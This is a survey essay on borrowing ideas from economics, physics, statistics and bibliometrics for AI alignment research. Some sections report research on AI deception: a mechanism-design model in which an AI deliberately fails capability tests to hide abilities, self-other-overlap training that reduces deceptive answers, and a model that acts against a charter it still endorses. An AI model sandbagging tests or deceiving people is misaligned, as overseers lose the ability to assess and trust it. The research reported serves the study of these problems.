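One grant has already produced a substantial work of economic theory, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026). The paper applies mechanism design, the study of how to write rules for people who have private information and aims of their own. In its model, an AI system has abilities and preferences that it knows but the human doesn't. The system can hide an ability by deliberately failing a test, but it can't fake one it lacks. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont had analysed this kind of one-sided deception among people in 1986.

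Suppose a developer tests a system and then decides which actions to permit. If more capable systems tend to have aims closer to the developer's, the developer can give more freedom to those that score well. Capable systems then have no reason to hide their abilities, and the developer does as well as if it had known each system's abilities and aims from the start. But if more capable systems tend to have aims further from the developer's, the developer would want to restrict those that score well, and those systems would fail the test on purpose. The best policy is then to ignore the test and give every system the same permissions.

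Another result suggests that old theory can sometimes work better for AI systems than for people. In 1988 Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that an auctioneer can use what bidders believe about one another to learn their private valuations. The scheme may require very large payments, so economists have usually treated it as a theoretical benchmark. Bergemann and colleagues point out that an AI system's rewards are only numbers, so a designer can make them as large as necessary without spending money. In their version, each system reports on the others and is rewarded for accuracy, which makes honesty worthwhile.

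The reasoning depends on AI systems having fairly stable preferences and responding to the rewards on offer. The scheme for several systems also needs them to hold distinct beliefs about one another. The economists present their examples as deliberately simple and preliminary, and hope they will lead to experiments. Even so, the paper gives a precise condition for when testing a system's abilities is useful and when it is futile, which alignment researchers didn't obviously have before.

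### The PIBBSS fellowship

Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), aims to support research on parallels between intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems. Its first summer fellowship, in 2022, brought together 20 fellows and 14 mentors. The organisers didn't need to know beforehand which theory would help, because they were betting that people trained in other sciences would notice connections for themselves.

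Their published reflections on that summer covered how the programme ran, but did not evaluate the research projects. When some readers asked for more about the projects, PIBBSS replied that it was difficult to judge them from partial outputs and from reasons that were often specific to one mentor, and offered to discuss a more detailed report privately with evaluators. This is understandable so soon after a summer programme, but it means that outsiders can't tell what share of the projects produced useful results. Nora and Dusan's *Retrospective* on the second fellowship, which ran from June to September 2023, also drew on a longer internal report.

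For 2024, PIBBSS reported that several researchers had moved into AI safety and that more senior fellows had produced more complete work. One mentor called a result "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", which would be respectable for a newcomer, but this is one opinion from someone involved in the programme. The result also concerns interpretability, which already attracts plenty of researchers. The organisers wanted a better balance of research directions the following year.

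It may be wrong to judge a fellowship like this by its average paper, since one very good idea could justify many unsuccessful projects. The most prominent candidate for such an idea comes from a 2024 paper on how language models represent uncertainty. Two of its five authors, Adam Shai and Lucas Teixeira, gave PIBBSS as an affiliation.

### Computational mechanics and the geometry of belief

The physicist James Crutchfield and colleagues began developing computational mechanics in the 1980s to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. The theory shows that predicting a process can be harder than generating it, because a machine that generates data has direct access to its own state, while an observer has to infer that state from the output. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues used the theory to predict what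 a network's internal activity should look like if the network predicts well.

Hidden Markov models generated the training data. Such a model moves at random among states that the observer cannot see, and emits a symbol at each step. The main experiment used one called Mess3, which has three states and emits the letters A, B and C. Suppose that at each step it stays in its current state with probability 90% and moves to each of the others with probability 5%. It then emits the letter that matches its new state 85% of the time, and each of the other letters 7.5% of the time.

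An ideal observer keeps a probability for each hidden state, called a belief state. If η is the row of probabilities before symbol x arrives, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from one given state to another while emitting x, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the example, an observer with no information starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). After seeing A, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If B comes next, it becomes about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Seeing B first and then A would give (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), so the order matters.

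Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each letter moves every point in the triangle into a smaller, distorted triangle near one corner. Repeating this for all possible sequences produces a fractal of triangles within triangles. The theory therefore makes a detailed prediction that someone looking at the training data would be unlikely to make.

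To look for the fractal, Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next letter, then recorded its final internal activations, each a list of 64 numbers. They calculated the correct belief state b for every input and used ordinary linear regression to find the weights W and offsets c that made

b ≈ Wa + c

as accurate as possible, where a is the list of activations. When they plotted the estimates, the fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training, so the transformer's design alone didn't create it. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and plotted the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point near the middle of the triangle.

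In Mess3, an observer's belief about the hidden state contains the same information as the next-letter probabilities, so a network that tracked only those probabilities would produce the same picture. The team therefore tried a second process, which emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the observer has to remember the first to predict the third. If the network tracks beliefs, its activations should differ in situations where the next-bit probabilities are identical.

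The distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in the distances between the network's representations of them, while the distances between next-bit probabilities explained 31%. The pattern was spread over several layers, and regression on any one layer failed to recover it.

According to the theory, a network that predicts as well as possible must keep this information somewhere, but a linear regression may not be able to find it. Somebody had already built a transformer by hand that solved the second task without representing beliefs linearly, so the linear relationship is an additional discovery about trained networks. Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had shown what the network represents, but not how it updates its beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) has since examined how the attention mechanism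 modifies the ideal update.

Later experiments have extended the result to real language models, but mostly with artificial data. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them new, without any further training. Linear regression recovered the belief states with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer. When the researchers replaced the part of the activity that represented the belief state with an unrelated belief, predictions became much worse, so the language models were apparently using it. The team had chosen processes that the language models could predict well. Shai and Paul Riechers, another author of the 2024 paper, also worked on this one.

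Evidence from ordinary text is weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write text while a hidden variable with eight states influenced its word choice. A small model trained on the text tracked the variable with an R² of 0.49. A control model scored 0.41 even though its training text never showed the order in which the states followed one another, so most of the score came from recognising the current state by its vocabulary. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma 2 for belief triangles that nobody had planted. In 5 of 13 candidates, the combined coordinates predicted the next word better than any single feature. Only one of those five also worked well when Levinson used it to steer the model.

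The regression needs the correct belief state for every input, which researchers can calculate only because they wrote the hidden Markov model themselves. Nobody can write such a model for English, so alignment researchers cannot yet use the regression to check a deployed model's belief about something important, such as whether a user intends harm. For now, computational mechanics has given interpretability a successful theory of small cases only.

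### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same result. Classical statistics mostly assumes one best setting. In a neural network, increasing one weight and reducing another can leave every output unchanged, so the best settings form lines, surfaces or more complicated shapes.

The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. Take all the parameter settings close to the trained ones whose loss is within ε of the minimum, and let V(ε) be their volume. As ε gets smaller,

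V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

apart from a logarithmic factor that sometimes appears. A few examples with two parameters, u and v, show what λ measures.

| Loss near the minimum | Region of low loss | λ | Region shrinks when ε falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | a disc | 1 | 100-fold |
| (u + v)² | a strip | ½ | 10-fold |
| (u + v)⁴ | a wider strip | ¼ | about 3-fold |

The data determine both parameters in the first case but only their sum in the second. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains that λ is always half the number of parameters in a classical model, so statisticians could measure complexity by counting parameters. In a neural network, λ can be far lower.

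This matters because λ affects which solution a learner should prefer. For a learner that follows Bayes' rule, the cost of a solution after n examples is approximately

nL + λ ln n,

where L is its average loss. Suppose that a simple solution has a loss 0.001 higher than a complex one, but a coefficient lower by 10. With 10,000 examples, the simple solution's extra loss adds only 10 to its cost, while its lower coefficient saves about 92. With a million examples, the figures are 1,000 and 138, so the complex solution wins. The preference switches at about 117,000 examples. The theory thus predicts that learning can proceed in fairly sudden stages. *Patterning* (2026) describes the other consequence, known as internal model selection, that a Bayesian learner prefers the simpler of two solutions with equal loss.

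Developers don't train networks by Bayes' rule, so experiments have to establish whether real training behaves similarly. Researchers estimate the coefficient by making many small random changes to the trained weights, favouring changes that keep the loss low. The formula in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) is

λ̂ = nβ (average loss after the changes − loss of the trained network),

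where β controls how strongly the procedure favours low loss. If the loss hardly rises, there are many equivalent settings nearby and λ is small.

In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked this estimate while training small transformers. It changed at recognisable stages, such as when the attention heads that continue repeated patterns formed. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes the evidence as largely retrospective. Researchers find the transitions after training and match them to known events. Nobody has yet shown that the coefficient can predict a transition, which developers would need in order to have warning of a new and dangerous ability.

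In November 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun reported a more demanding test in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They used interventions to identify a circuit for matching brackets in Pythia-1B, an open language model, then measured the loss around each of the model's 144 components at 154 points in training. As the loss around a component became more steeply curved, the component also tended to become more important to the task, with a typical correlation of 0.51.

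Most of this correlation reflected a trend across the whole model rather than anything specific to the bracket circuit. Curvature is a much older measure of a parameter's importance than the learning coefficient, so the result does little to show that the newer quantity is necessary. Ji and colleagues also found that, with the usual settings, the estimation procedure moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. An estimate made that way no longer describes the immediate surroundings of the trained network.

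Using the theory to influence training may be more promising than using it to forecast. *Patterning* reports a synthetic task in which several algorithms fit the training data perfectly. Choosing data that changed the coefficients of the competing solutions affected which one a network learned. If this worked in large models, developers could favour an honest strategy over a deceptive one that performs equally well in training. But they would first have to know what the two strategies look like inside the network and which is simpler.

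### AE Studio and self-other overlap

AE Studio funds its alignment research partly from a software consulting business, according to its AE Studio profile. Under its "neglected approaches" agenda, it tries out overlooked ideas quickly instead of committing to one theory. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that the equivalent of 15 people work on the agenda full time. According to the same entry, they prefer methods that make a system more capable as well as better aligned, because developers would have a commercial reason to adopt them.

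AE Studio's *We do alignment work on neglected approaches* justifies the agenda by saying that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect current methods to solve the problem in time. That is a good reason to explore neglected ideas, but not evidence that any particular one will work.

The agenda's best-known product is self-other overlap. Neuroscientists have found that people use partly the same brain activity to represent themselves and others, and have connected the overlap with empathy and generosity. AE Studio proposed training AI systems to have a similar overlap. Researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they refer to the model or to someone else, and record the activations for each. Fine-tuning then reduces

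D(A_self, A_other),

a measure of the difference between the two sets of activations, while trying to preserve the model's performance. The hope is that a model that represents other people's interests much as it represents its own will be less inclined to deceive them.

After an early experiment with a simple simulated agent, Marc Carauleanu, Michael Vaiana and colleagues at AE Studio tested the method on language models in late 2024. In their scenario, a model could mislead a burglar about which of two rooms contained a valuable object. Fine-tuning reduced deceptive answers from 73.6% to 17.2% in a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral, and from 100% to 9.3% in a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

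These are large effects on a narrow task, and many people would think it right to deceive a burglar. To be helpful, a model also has to distinguish itself from its users, whose knowledge and goals differ from its own. Too much overlap would damage that ability, and nobody knows whether a moderate amount would prevent more elaborate deception. One commenter on the original proposal argued that a system that can reflect on its own values might deliberately undo the training. Another replied that the same objection applies to any method of aligning a system that can modify itself. The reply is fair, but it means that self-other overlap is no better protected than more familiar methods.

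AE Studio's *AE and AI Alignment* lists a second borrowed idea, based on a neuroscientific theory that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. When the researchers trained networks to predict their own internal states as an extra task, the networks became simpler. One of the two measures of simplicity was Watanabe's learning coefficient, which another group had brought into alignment research.

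### Judging the yield

This kind of overlap makes the programmes hard to compare. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a co-author of the 2024 belief-geometry paper, worked at Timaeus, an organisation that promotes singular learning theory. Lau, who wrote up Irving's talk for the Alignment Project, had led development of the method for estimating the learning coefficient. In the talk, Irving named both theories among the bets that might complement mainstream interpretability. A few well-connected people account for several of the apparent successes, so counting each programme's achievements separately would count some twice.

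It is also hard to know what would have happened without the programmes. Riechers had worked on computational mechanics for years and might have applied it to transformers anyway. The economists are a better example of a programme making a difference, because their paper addresses problems specific to AI safety and they acknowledge AISI's grant. Researchers could learn more by following the 41 teams that reached the Alignment Project's shortlist but received no money. Those teams are the closest that any of the programmes has to a control group, though an imperfect one, since reviewers presumably preferred the stronger proposals.

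Most of the grants are less than a year old, so it would be unfair to expect many results. PIBBSS and AE Studio have had longer, but they mainly report papers, career changes and encouraging reactions, which are easier to produce than a method that developers adopt. A new theory can be worthwhile without immediate applications. The fractal is good evidence that an outside discipline can predict something surprising about neural networks, but much weaker evidence that outside disciplines can make them safer.

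The finding most immediately useful to developers comes from a project that did not draw on another discipline. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, which the Alignment Project partly funded, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined a technique in which developers continue pre-training on documents about how a model should behave. They taught a model a fictional charter for allocating trading ships, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the team changed 164 of the examples to favour profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time in such conflicts, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation. Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use the technique differently from the published versions.

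## Can one predict which older literatures will be useful?

Programmes that bring other disciplines into alignment mostly rely on experts to judge which disciplines look promising. Researchers who study science itself have examined, on a much larger scale, how scientists rediscover, revive and combine ideas. Their results help explain why useful work stays neglected, but are little help in choosing between neglected literatures.

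### Ideas with more than one discoverer

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists. The sociologist Robert Merton later collected 264 cases. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

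Two years later, Merton (1963) pointed out in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that people had been rediscovering this idea for at least a century and a half. He also argued that duplication isn't always a waste, because scientists often miss published results and a second discovery makes it more likely that somebody will use them.

Lists like these can't show how common multiple discovery is, because their compilers went looking for examples. According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics also complained that Ogburn and Thomas were imprecise about what counts as the same idea. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that start from a whole field instead. A shared database holds almost every protein structure that structural biologists have worked out, and 2.9% of these proteins involved independent discovery. A 1966 survey of scientists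 suggests a similar rate of about 2.5% per project.

The closest evidence on borrowing between disciplines comes from a study of evolutionary medicine, where a new technical term usually meant that someone had taken a concept from another field. Of 3,488 new terms that appeared again in a later year, 197 (5.6%) were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers shared an author, so the rate of independent borrowing is probably lower.

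Clancy uses such rates to estimate how long a missed idea would stay missed. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is 3% a year, the chance that nobody does within 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. At 10% a year, it is 12%. Ideas that look important in advance attract more people, so the higher rate is more realistic for them. This probably explains why Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, reported that almost all the technologies in surveys of inventions that had become important were independently invented by two or more teams.

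By this reasoning, the ideas most likely to stay lost are very important ones that seemed minor. Searching the older literature would help most with these ideas, but they are also the hardest to predict.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested Merton's claim on more than 40 million journal articles. They used the disruption index, which measures whether later authors cite a new paper instead of the work it built on:

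D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ).

Here Nᵢ counts later papers that cite only the new paper, Nⱼ those that cite both it and its references, and Nₖ those that cite only its references. With counts of 60, 20 and 20, D is 0.4. When several disruptive papers share the same most-cited reference, Li, Lin and Wu treat them as multiple discoveries. For example, they count Alonzo Church and Alan Turing as each having displaced Kurt Gödel's work on incompleteness.

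They found many such groups, and a few were much larger than Merton's model predicted. His model used a Poisson distribution, which assumes that each discovery has many potential discoverers, each with a small, independent chance of success. With an average of one discoverer per discovery, five or more people would make the same discovery in only about 1 in 270 cases. The larger groups fit Clancy's view that a few problems attract many researchers.

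Another of their results appears to count against searching other disciplines. Among the top 2% of papers by disruption, 62% shared a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.5% expected by chance. But the disruption index favours papers that make their source obsolete, which a borrowed method seldom does. For instance, researchers still cite Bradley and Terry after the introduction of direct preference optimization. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows that a single missing citation can move the index from −1 to 1, and that the index can hide a simultaneous discovery when one of the papers cites the other.

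### What happened when separated literatures met

Wars have occasionally stopped scientists from reading one another's work. Clancy describes a study which found that during the First World War, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%. The titles of papers from the two sides then became less alike each year until the war ended. Each side's literature came to contain work that the other lacked, because the scientists did not simply make the same discoveries in parallel.

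The Cold War separated American and Soviet mathematicians for much longer. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said he had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Soviet mathematicians turned out to have done a great deal of work on such problems. American mathematicians cited Soviet papers much more after the separation ended.

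This is about as close as history comes to an experiment in opening up a neglected literature, yet the overall benefit was hard to see. According to Clancy, neither the total number of mathematics papers nor their citations changed much. Competition from Soviet mathematicians for a limited number of American jobs may have hidden some of the gain. The most important results may also already have been known on both sides, through earlier exchange or separate discovery. And because the mathematicians shared a discipline, a Soviet theorem needed much less adaptation than a finding about courtroom testimony would need to be useful in training a language model.

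### Papers recognised decades later

Bibliometricians call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it goes almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly attracts many citations. van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, made what he believed was the first extensive count. Of about a million articles from 1988, 48 received no more than one citation a year on average for ten years, then more than 20 in the next four years. In his formula, doubling the number of citations after the awakening makes a case about 100 times rarer.

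His most extreme case was a 1986 physics paper by Larry Romans, which received no citations for ten years and then 64 in the next four. Joseph Polchinski had independently rediscovered the phenomenon it described, and a colleague remembered the paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, objected that earlier counts depended on arbitrary thresholds. They gave every paper a "beauty coefficient" instead:

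B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ).

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, and ℓₜ is the number the paper would have had if its citations had risen in a straight line from publication to their peak. The sum runs from publication to the peak year. A paper with no citations for ten years and 20 in year ten scores 90. If it had received two in each of years one to nine, it would score 36. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero.

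Ke and colleagues studied 22 million papers and found no clear boundary between ordinary papers and "sleeping beauties", which go largely unnoticed for years before attracting many citations. They also found that about 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. A 1977 paper by Wayne Zachary describing a small social network became popular about 30 years later, when researchers began using the network to test algorithms for finding communities.

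This is the best statistical evidence that old work in one discipline can become valuable to another. But all these papers had already woken up, so one can't infer from the 80% how many of the papers still asleep would be useful. A surge of citations also doesn't always mark a revival. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis "woke" in 2002 by this measure, although people had been using the method as a standard statistical tool for decades without citing him.

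The known predictors are weak. *Delayed Impact of Interdisciplinary Research* (2022) reports that, among papers from the 1970s, the most interdisciplinary tenth were 25% more likely to become sleeping beauties than the least interdisciplinary tenth. If one in 1,000 of the least interdisciplinary papers became a sleeping beauty, a reader would still have to go through 800 of the most interdisciplinary ones to find one. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016) reports that more than half of the sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science were application-oriented, but this helps with prediction only if the share is lower among papers that stayed forgotten.

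*Storyteller* (2022) looked for early signs of rediscovery in papers that cited both a sleeping beauty and the work that later drew attention to it. These papers were few and did not directly cause the later surge in citations. Ke and colleagues say that existing models of how papers gain citations cannot predict delayed recognition.

### Unusual combinations of sources

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, asked whether papers do better when they combine sources that rarely appear together. For every pair of journals in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers, they compared how often the pair occurred with how often it would occur if citations were shuffled at random. Each pair's z-score is its observed count minus its expected count, divided by the standard deviation of the shuffled counts. If shuffling produces a pair 100 times on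 average with a standard deviation of 20, and the pair actually occurs 40 times, its score is −3, which makes it unusual.

Uzzi and colleagues described each paper by its median score, which shows how conventional most of its sources are, and its 10th percentile, which shows how unusual its strangest combinations are. Papers that were highly conventional overall but included some unusual pairs were about twice as likely as the average paper to be among the most cited 5%, so roughly nine in ten still did not reach that group. They also found that teams were 37.7% more likely than single authors to add unusual combinations to familiar work. This fits the cases where borrowing an idea for alignment depended on a co-author from the older discipline.

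*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reproduced the main result with a different database, though the advantage has been shrinking since the 1960s. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (2019) compared the measure with labels that expert reviewers had given papers and found that the two mostly agreed, whereas a rival measure did poorly.

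However, *Co-citations in context* (2019) objects that the random shuffle ignores disciplines. It can replace a reference to a physics journal with one to a medical journal, although no physicist would choose between the two. In 2014 Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans found that discipline and journal strongly affect which combinations count as unusual. Three journals, *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, accounted for 9.4% of the unusual combinations. All three publish work from many disciplines, so citing one of them alongside a specialist journal may not combine distant ideas.

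Even if the effect is entirely real, it supports only the general advice to keep most of a project conventional and add something from outside. It doesn't help anyone choose among the about 50 million pairs that 10,000 journals can form. Citations are also a poor measure of usefulness in alignment, because a much-cited method may still fail to make a system safer.

### Why an older method might transfer

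The argument for prediction rests on similarities between problems rather than on citations. Economists have spent decades studying how to delegate work to someone with private information, psychologists how to measure attitudes they can't observe, and engineers how to infer a system's hidden state from its outputs. An alignment researcher who delegates to a model, measures a preference or reads a network's activations faces obstacles of the same form. Researchers in the older fields have therefore probably met those obstacles already and learned which obvious remedies don't work.

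A shared mathematical form also lets one check in advance whether a result should carry over. For debate, a careful reader in 2018 could have identified the useful older theorems without running experiments, by asking whether each still held with human judgment as a black box. Computational mechanics is even stronger evidence, because the theory specified the fractal before anyone looked for it in a transformer.

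The test works best in disciplines with exactly stated assumptions. Most of the successful borrowings came from such disciplines, including complexity theory, the statistics of choice and signal processing. This may be a real pattern, but an equation is also easier to trace to its source than a habit of asking better questions learned from an anthropologist.

### Where the resemblance may fail

The argument against prediction is that alignment may differ from older problems in the ways that matter. An essay on an alignment forum compares aligning AI systems with establishing a justice system, running a company, regulating a market, forming a habit and breeding dogs. In each case, someone tries to steer an intelligent system towards a goal they can state only imperfectly, and in most cases Goodhart's law is a danger.

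The essay then describes how companies and AI systems differ. A company depends on human minds, so it rarely changes much faster than its founder can follow, and the founder can refine its mission after watching what it does. An AI system may develop too quickly for that. Employees also share a lot of common sense with their employer, while an AI system may interpret an instruction in terms that no person would use. It may also be able to modify itself far more than people do.

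The essay acknowledges that several of these are differences of degree, which a theory can often accommodate. A theory of contracts, for example, doesn't necessarily fail because the agent works a thousand times faster. The essay concludes that alignment stands out mainly because it demands unusual precision about concepts such as goals and knowledge, since an engineer has to build something from them. If that is right, disciplines that rely on informal wisdom about people will transfer worst. One reader questioned whether the company was a good example, because clear missions and quick feedback make a firm more effective at whatever it is trying to do, good or bad.

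A difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees may be harder to accommodate. Older work on oversight often assumes that the overseer can understand the evidence once somebody presents it, or at least knows what the other party might do. Rahwan and Larson's work on honest argument made this assumption, so it did not help with flaws that nobody can find, and debate researchers had to develop new protocols for such flaws.

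The training methods to which an older literature might apply also change. An expert on pairwise comparisons who began adapting that literature to language models in 2022 would have found by 2026 that much of the innovation had shifted to rewards that a program can check. Spending years mastering a discipline is risky if training methods change every year, although its results may still apply to whatever replaces the current methods.

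People disagree widely about this. In an online discussion of how much academic research contributes to AI safety, one participant thought that work done for other purposes would probably not help with the core problems. Another expected progress on the hardest questions to come by luck, from academics who happened to know the right things. A third would not have been surprised if research lost only 10% of its value, or 98%, by being done without AI risk in mind. Those figures would justify anything from a wide search to almost none, so arguing from general principles has not settled much.

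### Outsiders and established experts

In a discussion of why AI safety research began with students and amateurs around 2000, one participant said that young people and outsiders usually pioneer new fields, because older researchers are attached to existing ideas and have more to lose. Another countered that established researchers had founded cryptography, the theory of computation, algorithmic information theory, decision theory and game theory.

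Both established experts and newcomers have founded fields. The examples therefore don't settle whether alignment researchers should recruit experts and read their work, or whether deep knowledge of an old literature might even get in the way. Alonzo Church was a professor when he helped found the theory of computation, while Turing was in his mid-twenties. John von Neumann was already famous when he wrote the founding book on game theory with Oskar Morgenstern, but Ralph Merkle was a student when he worked on public-key cryptography. A participant in the discussion noted that Gregory Chaitin was also very young when he helped invent algorithmic information theory.

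The examples come only from fields that succeeded. Nobody in the discussion counted the outsiders or professors who tried to start a field and failed. Without those numbers, even a complete list of founders couldn't show which group is more likely to succeed.

### The missing failures

The same problem affects the case histories of borrowing in alignment. Suppose researchers know of ten older literatures that provided a useful tool. The value of searching another depends on how many they searched to find those ten. If each search takes one person two months, the possibilities look like this:

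| Literatures searched | Share that provided a useful tool | Searching time per success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 4 months |
| 100 | 10% | 20 months |
| 1,000 | 1% | 200 months, or about 17 years |

The same ten success stories fit all three rows. Nobody has recorded the failures, because a researcher who spends two months reading about animal training, for example, and finds nothing useful has nothing to publish. Merton saw the same gap in the study of multiple discovery, where historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed.

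The failures would be difficult to count. "Economics" could be one literature or several hundred, and the narrower the definition, the smaller the share of literatures that prove useful. Some failures are only apparent, since a reader may give up on a literature that a specialist would have found useful. Successes are also uncertain when researchers would have reached the same tool by themselves, as they may have done with activation maximisation.

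### A fair test

A prospective experiment could avoid most of these problems. Researchers would list open alignment problems and, for each, the older literature they most expect to help. They would publish these predictions before anyone started reading. They would then draw the same number of other literatures at random from a fixed list and assign them to the same problems.

The random draws should come from a list containing only disciplines that study inference, incentives, judgment or complex systems, because almost any expert nomination would beat a draw from a list that included unrelated fields such as medieval poetry. Each literature would get the same effort, for example three months from one specialist and one alignment researcher. Neither should know whether experts nominated the literature or it was drawn at random, since people may work harder on an idea that experts have endorsed.

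After a fixed time, perhaps two years, independent judges would score the results, also without knowing which pairings experts had predicted. The researchers would need to set the criteria at the start. It would be reasonable to count a new method as a success if it beats a well-tuned existing one, and a theoretical result if it answers a question on the original list. The judges should also check that alignment researchers didn't already know the tool. A second round of scoring after five years would catch slower successes.

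The amount of work needed depends on how good the predictions are. If half of the predicted literatures proved useful and only 5% of the randomly chosen ones did, about 20 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Those 40 projects would take 20 person-years. If only 20% of the predicted literatures proved useful, the experiment would need roughly 80 in each group, or about 80 person-years. Don Swanson's method of linking literatures that don't cite each other could supply a third group, to test whether a machine predicts better than the experts.

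An easier version could start with predictions that are already public. AISI's 2025 list of research areas names disciplines that its staff considered underrated, and somebody could score those disciplines in 2027. This version would still lack a random comparison, but if AISI also published the projects that produced nothing, researchers could make a first estimate of the share that produced something.

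## Searching the older literature with machines

A specialist may need months to find out whether an unfamiliar literature contains anything useful for alignment. Researchers have tried to automate some of this kind of reading since the 1980s, and language models have made that much more practical. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and mathematics, because hardly anyone has tried it for alignment.

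### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published the hypothesis that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's syndrome, which he had worked out entirely from other people's articles. In Raynaud's syndrome, cold narrows the blood vessels in the fingers until blood stops flowing. About 2,000 articles covered the syndrome and about 1,000 covered fish oil in the diet, but the two groups did not cite each other. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* recounts that Swanson compared their titles by hand. Patients with Raynaud's tended to have viscous blood and platelets that clumped together easily, and a fatty acid in fish oil reduces both the viscosity and the clumping. Together, the published results implied that fish oil might help, but nobody had proposed it as a treatment before Swanson.

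Swanson's work started a field called literature-based discovery, which looks for new knowledge by connecting published results that nobody had put together. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (2025) describes its basic method as the ABC model. If one literature links A with B, and another links B with C, then A and C may be related even if no article mentions both. A researcher who already suspects a link between A and C can look for the B terms they share. A more ambitious search starts with A alone:

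1. Collect the articles on A and list the terms that are unusually common in them.
2. Search for each of these B terms and list the other subjects, C, that occur with it.
3. Discard every C that somebody has already connected with A.
4. Rank the rest, for example by how many B terms link them to A, and give the list to an expert.

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah at Albany Medical College soon tested fish oil on 32 patients. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), they randomly assigned patients to take capsules of fish oil or olive oil, then cooled their hands. After six weeks, the median time before blood stopped flowing had risen from 31 to 47 minutes in the fish-oil group. The treatment helped people who had Raynaud's alone but not those who had it because of another disease. Among patients with Raynaud's alone, the doctors could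 no longer bring on an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil, though these numbers are small.

In a letter to a journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) took the trial as support for his method. The trial does support the hypothesis, but Swanson doesn't say whether the doctors knew of his paper, and they gave their own physiological reason for trying fish oil. If they hadn't read his paper, they reached the idea without him at about the same time.

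The main difficulty with the method is the number of false leads. If a search finds 100 B terms and each leads to 200 other subjects, there are up to 20,000 candidates. Suppose 20 of them are worth pursuing, and a filter keeps 90% of those and 1% of the rest. The expert then receives 18 good leads and about 200 bad ones, and judging each lead can take days.

Researchers were slow to find out how serious this problem is. According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, ten years passed before anyone outside Swanson's group published an attempt to confirm or extend his work. Later researchers almost always tested their programs by checking whether the programs rediscovered Swanson's earliest findings. A program can pass that test and still produce hundreds of useless suggestions for every good one.

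These programs also depended on controlled vocabularies, the standard lists of terms that librarians assign to medical articles. Alignment has no such list, and papers in alignment and another discipline may describe the same problem in entirely different words. Kerr's insurance company, which judged its claims staff by counting complaints, had much the same problem as someone training a language model against a reward model, but a program that compares terms would be unlikely to connect them.

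### Lost solutions to mathematical problems

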